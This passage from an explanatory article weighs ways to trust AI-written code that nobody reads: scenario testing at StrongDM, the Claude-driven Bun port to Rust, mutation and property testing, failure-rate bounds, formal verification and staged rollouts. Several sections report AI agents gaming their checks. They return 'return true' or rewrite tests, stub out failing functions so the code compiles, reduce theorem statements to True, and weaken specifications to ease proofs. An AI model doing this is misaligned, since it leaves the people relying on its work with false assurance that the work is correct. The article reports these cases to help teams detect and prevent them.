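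Surveys are a weaker guide to failure rates than either dataset. DORA, Google's research programme on software delivery, concluded from a 2025 survey that strong engineering practices protect a company from the drawbacks of AI. Faros found the same deterioration in teams with strong practices as in others, and argues that developers feel more productive long before the resulting bugs and incidents affect their opinions. The disagreement remains unsettled because of the problems with Faros' own figures.

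In 2026, Undo and other sellers of debugging tools also surveyed engineers about AI-written code. These companies benefit if engineers believe debugging is getting harder. Their surveys collected opinions, so they can help show what worries engineers, but not how often software fails.

### Files that people rarely change

*To What Extent Does Agent-generated Code Require Maintenance?* examined whether developers spend a lot of time repairing code written by agents, as one might expect if that code were poor. It compared 508 files created by agents in 100 popular open-source projects with 508 created by people in the same projects and period, following each for at least six months.

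In the first month, the agents' files received about half as many commits (recorded changes) as the human files, although the gap narrowed from the fourth month. Over the whole study, agent files averaged 3.0 commits each and human files 3.3. Bug fixes made up 11.7% of commits to agent files and 16.8% of commits to human files. New features were more common in the agent files, which may mean that the agents' first versions lacked things people later wanted.

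People made about 83% of the later changes to files that agents had created, compared with 93% for files that people had created, so agents did a larger share of the work on their own files. The study identified agents by their account names, so it counted a change as human work if an agent wrote it but a developer submitted it under their own name. The true human share is therefore probably lower than 83%. The agents created these files before August 2025, and a team today would probably hand more of the later changes to an agent.

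People may leave a file alone for at least three reasons. It may work well and do everything its users need. It may be unused, so nobody finds its faults. Or developers may avoid it because they don't understand it. The study names all three but cannot separate them, because a project's history records what people changed but not how often the code ran or why they left it alone.

Code can look stable because developers avoid changing it. The shop's `stock_level` function, for example, returned zero for an unknown product. After the strange order, a developer who doesn't know what else depends on that zero may leave `stock_level` alone and add a check to `restock` instead. The history then shows a bug fix in `restock` and none in `stock_level`, but any other function that calls `stock_level` still has the problem.

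A company can find out more about its own code than the researchers could. It can use telemetry to check whether the file ever runs in production. If it does, engineers can count the incidents they have traced to it and check whether developers keep adding workarounds in the code that calls it. A file that runs constantly, causes no incidents and has prompted no workarounds is probably sound, whether a person or an AI wrote it.

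## Testing behaviour instead of reading code

Production records can show that a file works, but only after users have depended on it. Teams that have stopped reading code try to get similar evidence before release by running the software through many realistic situations and judging what it does. This is the strongest practical case for leaving code unread, because users experience only the software's behaviour, and a reviewer who reads a change is mostly trying to predict behaviour that the team could observe instead.

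### StrongDM's software factory

StrongDM's three-person AI team started in July 2025 with a rule against hand-written code. McCarthy, one of the three, says that the agents didn't get very far until the team added tests, and that they then began to cheat. A function that contains only `return true` passes a narrow test that expects the answer "true". An agent could also rewrite a test to match its code, because both were in the same codebase. The team settled on this process:

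1. People write a specification of what the system should do and the constraints it must respect.
2. They also prepare scenarios, which are stories about someone using the software from start to finish. The team often keeps these outside the codebase, where the coding agents can't see them.
3. Agents write the code.
4. Simulated users work through the scenarios, using imitation copies of the outside services that the software depends on.
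5. A language model judges whether each run would have satisfied the user.
6. The agents revise the code and repeat the process until the results are good enough. Nobody reviews the code.

The software manages people's permissions across connected services. In one invented scenario, a new salesperson appears in Okta, which handles staff logins. They ask for the sales folder in Google Drive and get it, then ask for the payroll folder and are refused. Willison (2026), in *How StrongDM’s AI team build serious software without even looking*, compares hidden scenarios to having an outside team try hard to break a product, which is effective but expensive.

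The imitation services, which StrongDM calls digital twins, cover Okta, Slack, Jira, Google Docs, Google Drive and Google Sheets. Real services limit how many requests a customer can send and may treat heavy testing as abuse. As Willison understood it, agents built each twin from the service's public documentation. Jay Taylor, who created the twins, added that the team aimed to make each one fully compatible with the most popular client libraries, which other programs use to connect to the real service. According to StrongDM's *Digital Twin Universe*, the team compares each twin with the live service until it stops finding differences. With the twins, it can run thousands of scenarios an hour, including failures that would be dangerous to cause in a real service.

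Much of StrongDM's software contains AI agents of its own, so the same scenario can turn out differently each time. The team therefore replaced pass or fail with a score:

satisfaction = runs that probably satisfied the user ÷ all runs observed

An average like this can hide a serious fault. Suppose a team runs 200 scenarios five times each, and 995 of the 1,000 runs are satisfactory, for a score of 99.5%. The five failures could be spread across different scenarios by chance, or they could all come from one scenario, in which a dismissed employee should lose access to customer data and never does. A team that sells security software would need to look at each scenario separately and accept no failures in some of them.

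### What is known about the results

Willison visited in October 2025 and saw working demonstrations of the coding agent, the twins and a swarm of simulated testers, all built in three months. The team has since released a store for agents' conversation histories, with about 32,000 lines of code. It also released three documents describing the design of its coding agent, which other people can give to their own agents to build from. So the process can produce working software quickly. But neither StrongDM nor Willison gives a defect rate, an incident count or a comparison with reviewed code, so there is no public evidence yet on whether the software fails more or less often than software people have read.

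The method is also expensive. McCarthy suggests that a team spending less than $1,000 a day on tokens per engineer has room for improvement. Willison puts this at about $20,000 a month per engineer and finds the approach far less interesting at that price.

Stanford Law School objects that the same kind of model writes the code and judges the result, so both may miss the same faults, and that no industry standard defines a sufficient satisfaction score. The first objection has some experimental support, since the models that judged finished code in Cuadron and Gupta's study did little better than chance. But judging whether a simulated salesperson got into the right folder is probably easier than judging code. StrongDM could measure how accurate the verdicts are by having people check a sample of them.

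### The test oracle problem

Every test needs a way to determine whether the software's behaviour is right, which software engineers call a test oracle. An oracle is easy to find for a function that sorts a list, because anyone can check that the result is in order. For most business rules, the right answer exists only in the owners' heads or in a specification that may be vague, so the oracle itself can be wrong, and running more tests won't fix that.

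Suppose that the owners of the online shop ask an agent for "free delivery on orders of $50 or more, and a $5 fee on the rest". The agent writes a function and a test:

```python
def delivery_fee(subtotal, discount):
    return 0 if subtotal >= 50 else 5

def test_free_delivery():
    assert delivery_fee(subtotal=55, discount=10) == 0
```

The owners meant $50 after any discount. A customer who buys $55 of goods with $10 off pays $45, so should also pay for delivery. The agent read "orders of $50" as the price before the discount when it wrote both the function and the test, so the test passes now and would fail if somebody corrected the function.

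Reading the code might not have prevented this. A careful reviewer might notice that the function ignores the discount, but would still have to ask the owners whether that was a mistake.

### Code that passes its tests and still falls short

METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) found that passing tests overstated the quality of agents' work. METR, which evaluates AI systems, had maintainers of open-source projects review agents' solutions to issues from SWE-bench Verified. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the solutions that passed the benchmark's tests, even after METR adjusted for inconsistency in their decisions. Four maintainers from three projects reviewed 296 contributions, according to The Decoder's *Half of AI-written code that passes industry test would get rejected*.

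The half of the solutions that maintainers rejected may include working code, since a maintainer may reject code for its style alone. Someone who thinks internal quality no longer matters could ignore those style rejections. The agents also dated from mid-2024 to late 2025 and, unlike human contributors, had no chance to revise their work after feedback, so METR doesn't present the result as a basic limit on what agents can do. But newer agents also fell short on Cuadron and Gupta's hidden tests, which judged only behaviour.

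Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise* warns that those taken from open-source pull requests may reject valid solutions.

### Ways to get a better oracle

A hidden test helps when the person who writes it understands the requirement independently of the agent. One of the shop's owners might write that a customer with $55 of goods and $10 off pays $50 in total, including delivery. The agent's function gives $45, so the test fails. But if another agent writes the hidden test from the same vague sentence, it may repeat the misreading. Hidden tests also become less informative when agents keep revising their code until the scenarios pass, because they gradually fit the code to those scenarios, even if they never see the text. To estimate quality fairly, a team needs some scenarios that it has never used for feedback.

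A property-based test states a rule that should hold for every input, and a tool then tries many generated inputs. For the shop, one such rule is that two customers who pay the same amount for their goods should pay the same for delivery:

```python
@given(paid=integers(0, 99), discount=integers(0, 19))
def test_same_payment_same_fee(paid, discount):
    discounted = delivery_fee(subtotal=paid + discount, discount=discount)
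    full_price = delivery_fee(subtotal=paid, discount=0)
    assert discounted == full_price
```

The faulty function breaks this rule whenever the goods cost at least $50 before the discount and less than $50 after it. This happens for 190 of the 2,000 possible pairs of numbers, or 9.5%. If the tool picks 100 pairs at random, the chance of missing the fault is 0.905¹⁰⁰, about one in 20,000. Choosing the right rule is the hard part. An agent that had misread the requirement might instead test that orders with the same price before discount have the same delivery fee, and its function would pass. But some useful rules don't depend on how the agent reads the requirement. For example, a total should never be negative, and a saved order should be the same when the program loads it again.

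Mutation testing checks the tests themselves. A tool makes small deliberate faults in the code, called mutants, and runs the tests on each one:

mutation score = mutants that make a test fail ÷ all mutants

Here are three mutants of `delivery_fee`, run against the agent's original test:

| Change to the function | Does the test fail? | What this tells the team |
|---|---|---|
| Free delivery above $50 instead of from $50 | No | No test has an order of exactly $50 |
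| Fee of $6 instead of $5 | No | No test has an order that pays for delivery |
| Free delivery from $60 instead of $50 | Yes | The test does check this much |

The score is one in three, so the test is weak. A function that always returned zero would pass it, like StrongDM's `return true`. But mutation testing doesn't show whether the original code is right. If the tool happened to change the function to subtract the discount before comparing with $50, it would have corrected the function. The agent's test would then fail, and the tool would count the correction as a fault that the test had caught.

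The last remedy is to compare the new program with an older one that people trust. A team runs both on the same inputs and investigates every difference. The team doesn't have to work out the right answers in advance, but the new program may repeat the old one's mistakes. This works only when the new program is meant to behave like the old one.

### Porting Bun from Zig to Rust

Bun, a program that runs JavaScript outside a web browser, is a favourable case for this approach. Most of its code was in Zig, a language in which programmers release memory by hand, and mistakes in doing so kept causing leaks and crashes. Rust's compiler rejects many of these mistakes. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes how Claude translated 535,496 lines of Zig into Rust in 11 days. Sumner created Bun and works for Anthropic, which bought it in December 2025.

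The Zig program already defined the right behaviour, and Bun had a large set of tests. Its developers had written them in TypeScript, a language that Bun itself runs, so the same tests could check both versions. On one version of Linux there were 60,624 tests, containing almost 1.4 million individual checks. The work went as follows:

1. Sumner spent about three hours with Claude writing a guide to translating Zig patterns into Rust. Agents then worked out how long the program needs to keep each piece of data in memory.
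2. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies of Claude translated all 1,448. Two more copies reviewed each change. They saw the change but not the reasoning behind it, and had instructions to assume that it was wrong.
3. Agents fixed about 16,000 compiler errors.
4. Agents fixed the failing tests until everything passed on all six platforms. In two days, the number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23.

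During the third step, when told to get the code to compile, Claude replaced functions that had errors with empty stand-ins. Empty functions compile, so compilation alone is weak evidence that code works. Sumner also noticed long comments justifying workarounds, and told the reviewing agents to reject any workaround that needed a paragraph to defend it. The shortcuts stopped within a few hours.

Sumner merged the new version on 14 May 2026, after checking that the tests were running and that nobody had skipped or deleted any. The work cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's public prices. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year. Sumner also read much of the Rust side by side with the Zig, so the port is not an example of unread code. Gergely, writing in the engineering newsletter *The Pulse*, thinks other teams could repeat the method if they have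 an extremely robust set of tests and a motivated engineer who knows the codebase very well.

### The bugs that appeared afterwards

By July, Bun's team knew of 19 regressions, meaning things that had worked before the port and then broke, and had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in Zig and Rust but behaves differently. In one case, the program updated a list inside an assertion, a line that checks whether something is true. Zig runs the contents of such a line in every build, but the Rust version runs only in the builds that developers use for debugging. In the builds that users receive, the list was no longer updated, and a feature that reloads edited web pages broke in certain cases.

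Another regression came from a placeholder number that an agent had left in the code. It cut the number of long file names that Bun could store from 8.4 million to 270,272, and real projects reached the new limit. The same change exposed an old off-by-one error, which the agents had copied from the Zig code.

Claude Code has run on the Rust version of Bun since a release on 17 June. Startup became 10% faster on Linux, and Sumner says that otherwise barely anyone noticed the change. Willison (2026) inspected an installed copy and confirmed that it contained a version of Bun that was not yet public.

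The general release of Bun 1.4 followed in August. For this release the team also used Node.js, an older and more widely used program for running JavaScript, as a second standard, and version 1.4 passes 1,517 more of Node.js's tests than before. Even so, *Bun v1.4.1* (2026), the release notes from two weeks later, lists at least 15 fixes for regressions that first appeared in 1.4.0. For example, web requests with a time limit of four seconds or less timed out too early, and on Macs some addresses on private company networks stopped working. The port may not have caused all of these regressions, because version 1.4 also added many features.

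The port also removed bugs. Sumner counts 128 that users can reproduce in the last Zig version but not in 1.4.0. The old tests had missed those as well, even with more than a million checks. On this evidence the port succeeded, and a large set of tests was enough to make it usable within weeks, though the tests missed some differences that users would run into.

### Failures that scenarios tend to miss

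Many of these bugs needed conditions that a person writing an ordinary scenario wouldn't think to include:

| Condition | Example | Why an ordinary scenario misses it | A test that could catch it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rare timing | An old plan overwrote a new one at AWS | Events usually happen in a harmless order | Pause one process at the dangerous moment |
| Unusual data | Text with a stray extra byte crashed the Rust version of Bun | People write scenarios with tidy data | Feed in large amounts of malformed text |
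| Size or load | A project had more file names than Bun could store | Test projects are small | Generate an enormous project |
| Long use | Bun's memory use grew with every file it read | Each scenario ends quickly | Repeat the task for hours and limit the memory |
| Unusual surroundings | Database connections were dead after a machine woke from a pause | Test machines stay awake | Pause and wake the machine during the test |

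The last two examples come from Prisma, which hosts customers' programs on Bun and pauses them when they are idle. After a pause, the Zig version still treated its dead database connections as live, so new queries waited forever without an error. In a test of the memory problem, the Zig version used more than 900 MiB after reading the same file about 96 times, while the Rust version stayed near 118 MiB through 4,096 reads. Prisma had found both problems under real load. It launched its service on the unfinished Rust version because it passed the tests that the stable Zig version failed.

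Some faults never produce a wrong answer. Bun's notes for version 1.4.2 describe a leak, introduced in 1.4.1, that kept old data in memory while the program still returned correct values. A scenario that checks only what the user sees would pass until the program ran out of memory.

Digital twins can help with some of these conditions. A team can make a twin respond slowly or return errors on demand, which it can't do with the real Okta. StrongDM also lists repeatable conditions as an advantage, and they make failures easier to reproduce. But if events happen in the same order every run, a fault that needs a different order will never appear, so the team would have to vary the delays deliberately. A twin can also become out of date when the real service changes.

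Random testing can cover unusual inputs that people wouldn't think of. Since the port, Bun's team has run a fuzzer around the clock on the parts of Bun that read text formats. A fuzzer generates huge numbers of odd inputs and favours those that reach new parts of the code. By July it had run this code 100 billion times, which led to around 15 proposed fixes. Fuzzing is best suited to finding crashes, because detecting a crash doesn't require knowing the correct output.

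Each test in the table's last column is easy enough to run once somebody has thought of it. But somebody who only observes AWS's software from outside has no reason to pause it just after it checks a plan's age, so in practice a person or an agent may have to read the code to design the best tests of its behaviour.

### How much a run without failures proves

Suppose that a team runs *n* scenarios and none of them fail. The true failure rate, *p*, could still be above zero. If the runs are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. To find the highest rate that is still reasonably compatible with this result, statisticians look for the value of *p* that makes this chance 5%:

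(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*) ≈ 3/*n*

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3. If the true rate were above 3/*n*, the team would have had less than a 5% chance of a clean result, so 3/*n* is the 95% upper bound:

| Runs with no failures | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures still possible per million uses |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 30,000 |
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 3,000 |
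| 10,000 | 0.03% | 300 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 3 |

At 3,000 scenarios an hour, a team could complete 72,000 runs in a day. If all of them succeeded, the bound would be one failure in 24,000 uses. Lowering it to one in a million would require three million clean runs, or about six weeks of testing. Strictly speaking, the team would also have to start again after every change to the code, and agents may change the code many times a day. Testing at this speed therefore can't give much assurance before release against faults that happen only once in millions of uses.

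If the judge recognises only half of the failures, the bound doubles to 6/*n*. The bound for new situations is also higher when the runs repeat the same scenarios. If the 72,000 runs are 50 scenarios repeated 1,440 times each, they show that those 50 situations work reliably, but as evidence about other situations they are closer to 50 runs, for which the bound is 6%. Even the 6% bound assumes that the 50 scenarios were picked at random from real use.

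The runs also have to resemble production. Suppose that 1% of real requests are of a kind the scenarios leave out, such as requests that arrive just after a machine wakes up. All of these could fail without the tests showing it. Even if 72,000 independent runs covering the other 99% all pass, the upper bound on the failure rate in production is about 1.004%, nearly all of it from the untested requests. Running the same scenarios for another month would barely change that figure, but adding scenarios for the missing requests could lower it a lot.

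## Proving that code meets a specification

A team can run scenarios for only some of the situations its software will encounter, but a proof can cover all of them. In formal verification, someone writes the specification in a logical language that a computer can process. A person or an agent then writes a proof that every possible run of the program satisfies the specification, and a program called a proof checker accepts or rejects the proof.

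Verification tools differ in how much of the proof they find automatically. In Dafny, and in Verus, which works on Rust programs, the author adds the specification and some hints to the code, and a solver works out most of the proof. In Lean and Rocq (formerly called Coq), the author writes more of the proof, and a small program called a kernel checks every step. Yao (2026) explains in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* that formal verification is still rare in production because earlier projects took so much expert work.

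Formal proof suits code that nobody reads, because the checker's result doesn't depend on how readable the code is, and nobody has to read the proof either. But people still have to trust the checker, the specification, and the proof's assumptions about the rest of the system.

### A sorting function with half a specification

Suppose the online shop wants a function that puts order numbers in ascending order. This is a specification and a program that meets it, in notation close to Dafny's:

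```
method Sort(input: seq<int>) returns (output: seq<int>)
  ensures forall i, j :: 0 <= i < j < |output| ==> output[i] <= output[j]
{
  output := [];
}
```

The `ensures` line is a postcondition, a condition the result must satisfy. Here, no number in the output may be larger than a number that comes after it. The program ignores its input and returns an empty list, which meets the condition because it contains no numbers. Dafny therefore accepts the program, and the proof is valid, even though the program loses all the shop's orders.

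The specification also has to require that the output is a rearrangement of the input:

```
  ensures multiset(output) == multiset(input)
```

A multiset records how many times each value occurs and ignores order. The multiset for the input [7, 3, 7] contains one 3 and two 7s, which rules out the empty list and [3, 7], which is missing a 7. Only [3, 7, 7] meets both conditions. Any list of numbers has exactly one such answer, so these two lines fully specify what the function should return.

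An agent now has to write a real sort. It could insert the numbers into the output one at a time (`Ordered` is short for the first condition):

```
  output := [];
  var i := 0;
  while i < |input|
    invariant 0 <= i <= |input|
    invariant Ordered(output)
    invariant multiset(output) == multiset(input[..i])
  {
    output := Insert(output, input[i]);
    i := i + 1;
  }
```

Dafny can't try every possible list, so the agent supplies invariants, which are statements that hold before and after each pass through the loop. Here the invariants are that the output so far is in order and that it contains exactly the first `i` numbers of the input. Both hold before the first pass, when `i` is 0 and the output is empty. If they hold before a pass and `Insert` puts the next number in the right place, they still hold afterwards. When the loop ends, `i` has reached the end of the input, so the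 output contains all the numbers in order, however long the list is.

`Insert` needs its own specification and proof. It also needs a precondition (`requires` in Dafny) because it works only on a list that is already sorted.

### How often agents can write code and prove it

Bursuc, Ehrenborg and colleagues (2025), in *A benchmark for vericoding*, gave language models formal specifications and asked for both the code and a proof that it met the specification. Off-the-shelf models succeeded on 82% of tasks in Dafny, 44% in Verus and 27% in Lean, usually with five attempts and the error messages from each failure.

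The Lean figure is out of date. Yao reran 423 of the Lean tasks in 2026, letting models work as agents that could search Lean's mathematical library. GPT-5.4 solved 95.0% of them with up to 50 model calls per task. Yao found that newer American closed models did little better than older ones under the original procedure with reasoning turned off, so much of the improvement probably came from the longer agentic process.

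Results on VERINA, a set of 189 Lean tasks, support this. OpenAI's o3 proved only 4.9% of them in one attempt each (Ye, 2026, *VERINA*). *Eureka* (2026) lists four agent systems that revise their work using Lean's feedback, all of which prove at least 84.7%. General-purpose models without that feedback proved 10.6% to 19.6%, even with 128 attempts. A proof checker gives unusually good feedback because it can identify the step that fails and rejects arguments that are plausible but invalid.

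The language still matters, at least for weaker models. *AlgoVeri* (2026) reports that Gemini 3 Flash succeeded on 40.3% of 77 algorithms in Dafny, 24.7% of them in Verus and 7.8% in Lean. Proving existing code correct is easier than writing code and proof together. *FORALL-LEAN-AGENT for Auditable Reasoning in Formal Mathematics and Software Verification* (2026) reports that ordinary coding agents completed 93 to 100 of 100 proofs taken from existing Lean projects.

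Whole programs are harder to prove correct because their parts depend on one another. *Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 90 minutes to implement and prove each of 43 Lean projects. The best agent, using GPT-5.5, proved 87.3% of the individual specifications but finished only 27 of the projects. The specifications it couldn't prove tended to depend on a few facts about the whole project that it had never discovered. Newer models have probably improved on this.

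### Operating systems and compilers

In *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level*, Kaashoek and Zeldovich (2026) used Claude Code to verify xv6, a small teaching operating system. Its kernel, the part that controls the hardware, has 6,657 lines of C and assembly. The proof has about 1.6 million lines of Rocq, or about 240 for each line of the kernel. The work took 102 days, including developing the proof framework. The researchers planned the proof in detail and worked closely on the specifications, but did not inspect the proofs.

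One of their theorems is that when a user types `echo hello world`, the system can print only `hello world` or one of a list of permitted errors, whatever order the processor cores take turns in and even if the power fails. Like the first version of `Sort`, this theorem would be true of a system that never printed anything, so the researchers ran xv6 to check that it does print output.

The work uncovered 11 bugs in xv6. One involved two parts of the kernel that shared an output buffer. Each checked for room before writing, but both checks could pass when only one space was left, and the two writes would then overfill the buffer. As in the DynamoDB race, the state could change between the check and the write. The proof has to cover every timing, so the researchers couldn't complete it until they fixed the bug.

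The proof applies to the exact bytes of the compiled kernel, so any change to the source code breaks it. An agent could repair the proof within several hours each time, which is work few people would want to do.

The largest verified program that agents have worked on may be CompCert, a C compiler with a proof that its output behaves like the original program. Its first verified version took about three person-years. *CompCert4Lean* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes how one expert directed agents to move a much larger version from Rocq to Lean in about six weeks, using at least 83.5 billion tokens. Only three of the expert's 1,071 messages gave technical direction. The agents had a finished proof to follow, though, so this was easier than proving a new compiler. Lean's creator, Leonardo de Moura, noted in February 2026 that agents had written a 100,000-line C compiler in two weeks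 but could not yet prove it correct (*When AI Writes the World’s Software, Who Verifies It?*).

In *The Prover Is the Judge*, Philipp (2026) had agents write security software in SPARK, a version of the Ada language designed for proof. One encryption component took about six hours of human supervision. A junior developer had needed six weeks for a comparable one, so the agent's version took about a fortieth of the human time, though this is a single comparison. The agent had copied the same logic for several variants of the component, and some of its comments didn't match the code. These flaws don't harm users if the proof covers the behaviour they need, but anyone who changes the component still has to deal with the flaws.

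### Who writes and checks the specification

A specification is usually much shorter than the code and proof together, so a person could read it and skip the rest. But the shop's owners probably can't read logic, and agents often write the specifications too. An agent that misreads "orders of $50 or more" as referring to the price before discount can repeat the mistake in the specification, as it did in its test, and then prove that `delivery_fee` meets that mistaken specification.

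Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026), in *Verified but Vacuous*, found that "verified" can mean very little. They reproduced an earlier system that has a model write Dafny and then translates it into Python. Dafny accepted 99.1% of its programs on a standard set of coding problems, but 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition at all. Dafny had checked other things, such as whether each program finishes, but nobody had stated what the answer should be. (The system's own example prompt had no postcondition, and the model copied that pattern.)

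The researchers' own system requires each component to refer to a separate specification. Even so, 11.5% of its fully verified programs failed hidden tests on one benchmark and 14.8% on another. Weak specifications are a likely reason, although translation or test errors could account for some of the failures.

Models have particular difficulty writing a good specification when they can see faulty code. *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026) gave models a written requirement and an implementation that was sometimes wrong. When the implementation was wrong, the models could produce specifications that were too weak to expose the mismatch, or that followed the code instead of the requirement. A team that asks an agent to specify its existing software therefore risks proving that the code meets a specification containing the same bugs. *Intent Formalization*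 (2026) describes older experiments in which postconditions written by models caught one in eight real bugs in large Java projects. Such postconditions are useful given how little effort they take, but they are far from a full statement of what the software should do.

One remedy is to test the specification on examples. Some tools turn a postcondition into a small program and check that it accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. The shop's owners could supply the example of a customer who buys $55 of goods with $10 off and should pay for delivery. The agent's specification would accept a delivery fee of zero for that order, so the owners would discover the mistake without reading any logic.

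Experts can also miss an empty specification. Early in the CompCert port, agents had reduced 1,091 theorem statements to `True`, which is trivial to prove, and the project still compiled. Wang and colleagues caught this by having other agents compare every statement with the original before the main proof work began. Kaashoek and Zeldovich discovered late in their project that their theorem about recovering files after a crash was worthless, because it assumed that the disk returned to its original contents at every restart. An agent had recorded this assumption in a long design document that the researchers had not read in full.

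Although a machine checked every proof, agents in the xv6 project would also weaken a specification to make its proof easier when both were in the same file. The researchers put each function's specification and proof in separate files so that agents knew which files to leave alone.

People can weaken specifications too. *After Cheap Discovery* (2026) warns that a team under pressure to release may relax a specification until the proof passes, and recommends reviewing changes to specifications as carefully as changes to code.

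### What a proof leaves out

Most specifications cover a program's results but not its speed. Breen, Letson and colleagues (2026), in *AxDafny*, had an agent write verified solutions to programming-contest problems, then translated them into Python and ran the contest's tests. Of 127 verified solutions to easy and medium problems, 89 ran out of time or memory, and none gave a wrong answer. Part of the slowness came from the translation, but the agent had also chosen simple, slow methods that were easier to prove. In production, a verified function could still cause an outage by being too slow.

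An attacker may also be able to work out an encryption key from small differences in a program's response times. *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) proves that its code computes the right results, but not that it resists such attacks. The proof also assumes that other programs call the code correctly and compile it for a supported type of processor, so a mistake in the build settings could mean the proof no longer applies.

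Proofs about hardware depend on a model of the hardware. *SafeJIT* (2026) describes two bugs that survived a machine-checked proof of a program that generates machine code. The agent that wrote the code made optimistic assumptions about the processor, and the model of the processor contained the same assumptions. An agent based on a different AI model found both problems in minutes when asked which assumptions were unrealistic.

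The compiler and the runtime (the supporting code a program needs while it runs) are often outside the proof as well. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* reports that fuzzing a verified version of zlib, a data compression library, revealed a memory error in Lean's runtime. Proofs also usually assume that outside services behave as described. Philipp's proofs check that the software uses its network connection and source of random numbers as their descriptions require, but not that either one matches its description.

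### Types and memory safety

A type system is a cheaper and more limited kind of proof, which the compiler checks every time it builds the program. The shop's `stock_level` function returned zero for an unknown product, and `restock` then ordered an item that didn't exist. In Rust, the function could instead have this signature:

```rust
fn stock_level(code: &str) -> Option<u32>
```

`Option<u32>` means either a whole number or nothing. The compiler won't let `restock` compare this directly with zero, so whoever writes `restock` has to decide what to do about an unknown product. An agent could still treat "nothing" as zero, which would bring the bug back. But that decision would now be in `restock`, where someone investigating the strange order would look first.

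Memory-safe languages rule out another class of faults, such as using memory after the program has released it. Rust prevents these faults in ordinary code, but programmers can mark a section "unsafe" and take responsibility for its memory safety themselves. A talk published by Lean (2026) attributes about two-thirds of vulnerabilities in Rust software to unsafe code, so it is sensible to focus proofs or human review there. Proofs don't always find new bugs in such code. *Verifying the Rust Standard Library* (2026) reports no previously unknown memory-safety vulnerabilities and attributes this to the library's existing tests.

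SPARK can also prove that a program has no run-time errors, such as a number growing too large for its storage. Most of Philipp's software has only this guarantee. Proving it requires much less specification than proving that results are correct, because run-time errors are defined the same way for every program.

### Investigating a failure in proved software

Suppose that the shop uses the proved version of `Sort`, and a customer complains that an order is missing from their list. The proof rules out the possibility that the function's code dropped the order, so an engineer can look elsewhere without reading that code. The main suspects are now the things the proof took for granted:

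| Suspect | What may have happened | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| The released version | Someone changed the function after the proof | Compare the released code with the proved code |
| The input | The database query left the order out | Log what `Sort` receives |
| The specification | It allows a result that the owners don't want | Show the owners an example |
| The compiler or runtime | A fault there changed the result | Run the same input on a different build |
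| Time and memory | The page gave up before the list was ready | Look at response times |

Most of these checks use telemetry or compare versions, so they don't depend on how readable `Sort` is. But the team must know exactly what it proved and which version it released, which can be complicated when the proof is about a separate model of the program. In *SWE-Proof* (2026), agents fix real software issues with machine-checked proofs, but testing and auditing have to establish that the running code matches the version in the proof.

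Philipp's project includes a real investigation of this kind. An agent wrote software for SSH, a protocol for secure remote connections, and proved it free of run-time errors. The software connected to the widely used OpenSSH program, but the first encrypted message failed. The proof ruled out a memory error or an overflow, but it did not cover whether the encryption keys were right, because nobody had specified how to calculate them. The agent had swapped two fields in that calculation. Someone still has to compare the code with the published standard to find a mistake like this, and clear code makes that easier.

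## Limiting damage and choosing which code people review

Tests and proofs miss some faults, so a team also has to limit the harm a fault can do before somebody stops it. LeadDev's *We’re on call for code nobody wrote* (2026) argues that this should now come first. Some companies require engineers to explain an agent's change in their own words before merging it, and others require a person to review every change. The article predicts that such rules will fail because the amount of code is growing faster than any team's capacity to read it. It cites a projection of 14 billion commits on GitHub in 2026, up from about 1 billion in 2025. It recommends that teams invest instead in noticing failures quickly and limiting how far they can spread.

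The article also calls the behaviour of the running system the only remaining source of truth, which is an overstatement because nobody could have explained the DynamoDB failure from telemetry alone. But responders can often restore service without an explanation, and containment only has to give them time to do so.

### Releasing to a few users first

In a staged release, a team gives a new version to a small share of users and watches for trouble before giving it to more. One way to do this is with a feature switch:

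```python
def basket_price(customer, basket):
    if switches.on("new_discounts", customer):    # on for 1% of customers
        return new_price(customer, basket)
    return old_price(customer, basket)
```

The percentage is a setting outside the program, so the shop can raise it gradually, or set it to zero without releasing new code.

Suppose the shop handles a million price requests a day and the new calculation fails on 2% of the requests it receives. If every customer gets the new calculation, 20,000 requests fail each day, compared with 200 if the switch sends it only 1% of requests.

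How much this helps depends on how fast the team reacts. Suppose an alarm goes off after ten failures and an engineer then takes 30 minutes to turn the new calculation off:

| Who gets the new version | Time until the alarm | Failures during the response | Total failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 43 seconds | 417 | 427 |
| 1% of requests | 72 minutes | 4 | 14 |

The alarm takes much longer to go off under the staged release, but far fewer customers are affected while the engineer responds. An automatic rollback shortens the response. If the monitoring system restored the old version within a minute, even a full release would cause only about 24 failures.

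Both methods work only if the monitoring system can detect the failure. If `new_price` discards a database error and charges full price, as the second version of the shop's discount lookup does, every request appears to succeed and no alarm goes off. Containment therefore depends on whether the code reports its failures, which is one part of internal quality.

A small release is also a weak test for rare faults. Even if 10,000 requests produce no failures, there could still be about 300 failures a day after a full release.

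*Owning Code in the Age of AI*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, lists other ways to contain a failure. Permission boundaries limit what each program can reach. Tenant isolation keeps each customer's data and traffic separate. A circuit breaker stops a program from calling a service that keeps failing, so the caller doesn't get stuck too. The post also recommends keeping better records of what the system does, because engineers can no longer assume they know this from the source code. For the shop, a useful record would include the version that handled each request and the position of every switch.

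The post advises teams to release quickly and watch what happens, but it raises the objection that users then suffer from the mistakes. It suggests recording real usage and replaying it in an isolated copy of the system. This would reveal many of the same faults as a staged release without exposing users to them.

### Damage that a rollback cannot undo

A rollback restores the old program but not the old data. If the new calculation saved wrong totals for 1% of orders, those totals stay in the database after the shop turns the calculation off, and other programs may already have put them on invoices. To correct the totals, someone has to work out which orders the faulty version handled. This is easy if the shop recorded the version with each order, and may be impossible if it didn't.

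A leaked secret is worse, because one exposure can be enough to cause harm. A team can replace a password that appeared in a public log, but it can't make customers' medical details private again.

Some faults build up too slowly for a staged release to catch. Microsoft's faulty July update, for example, caused no outage until November. A memory leak can also look harmless the whole time people are monitoring the new version.

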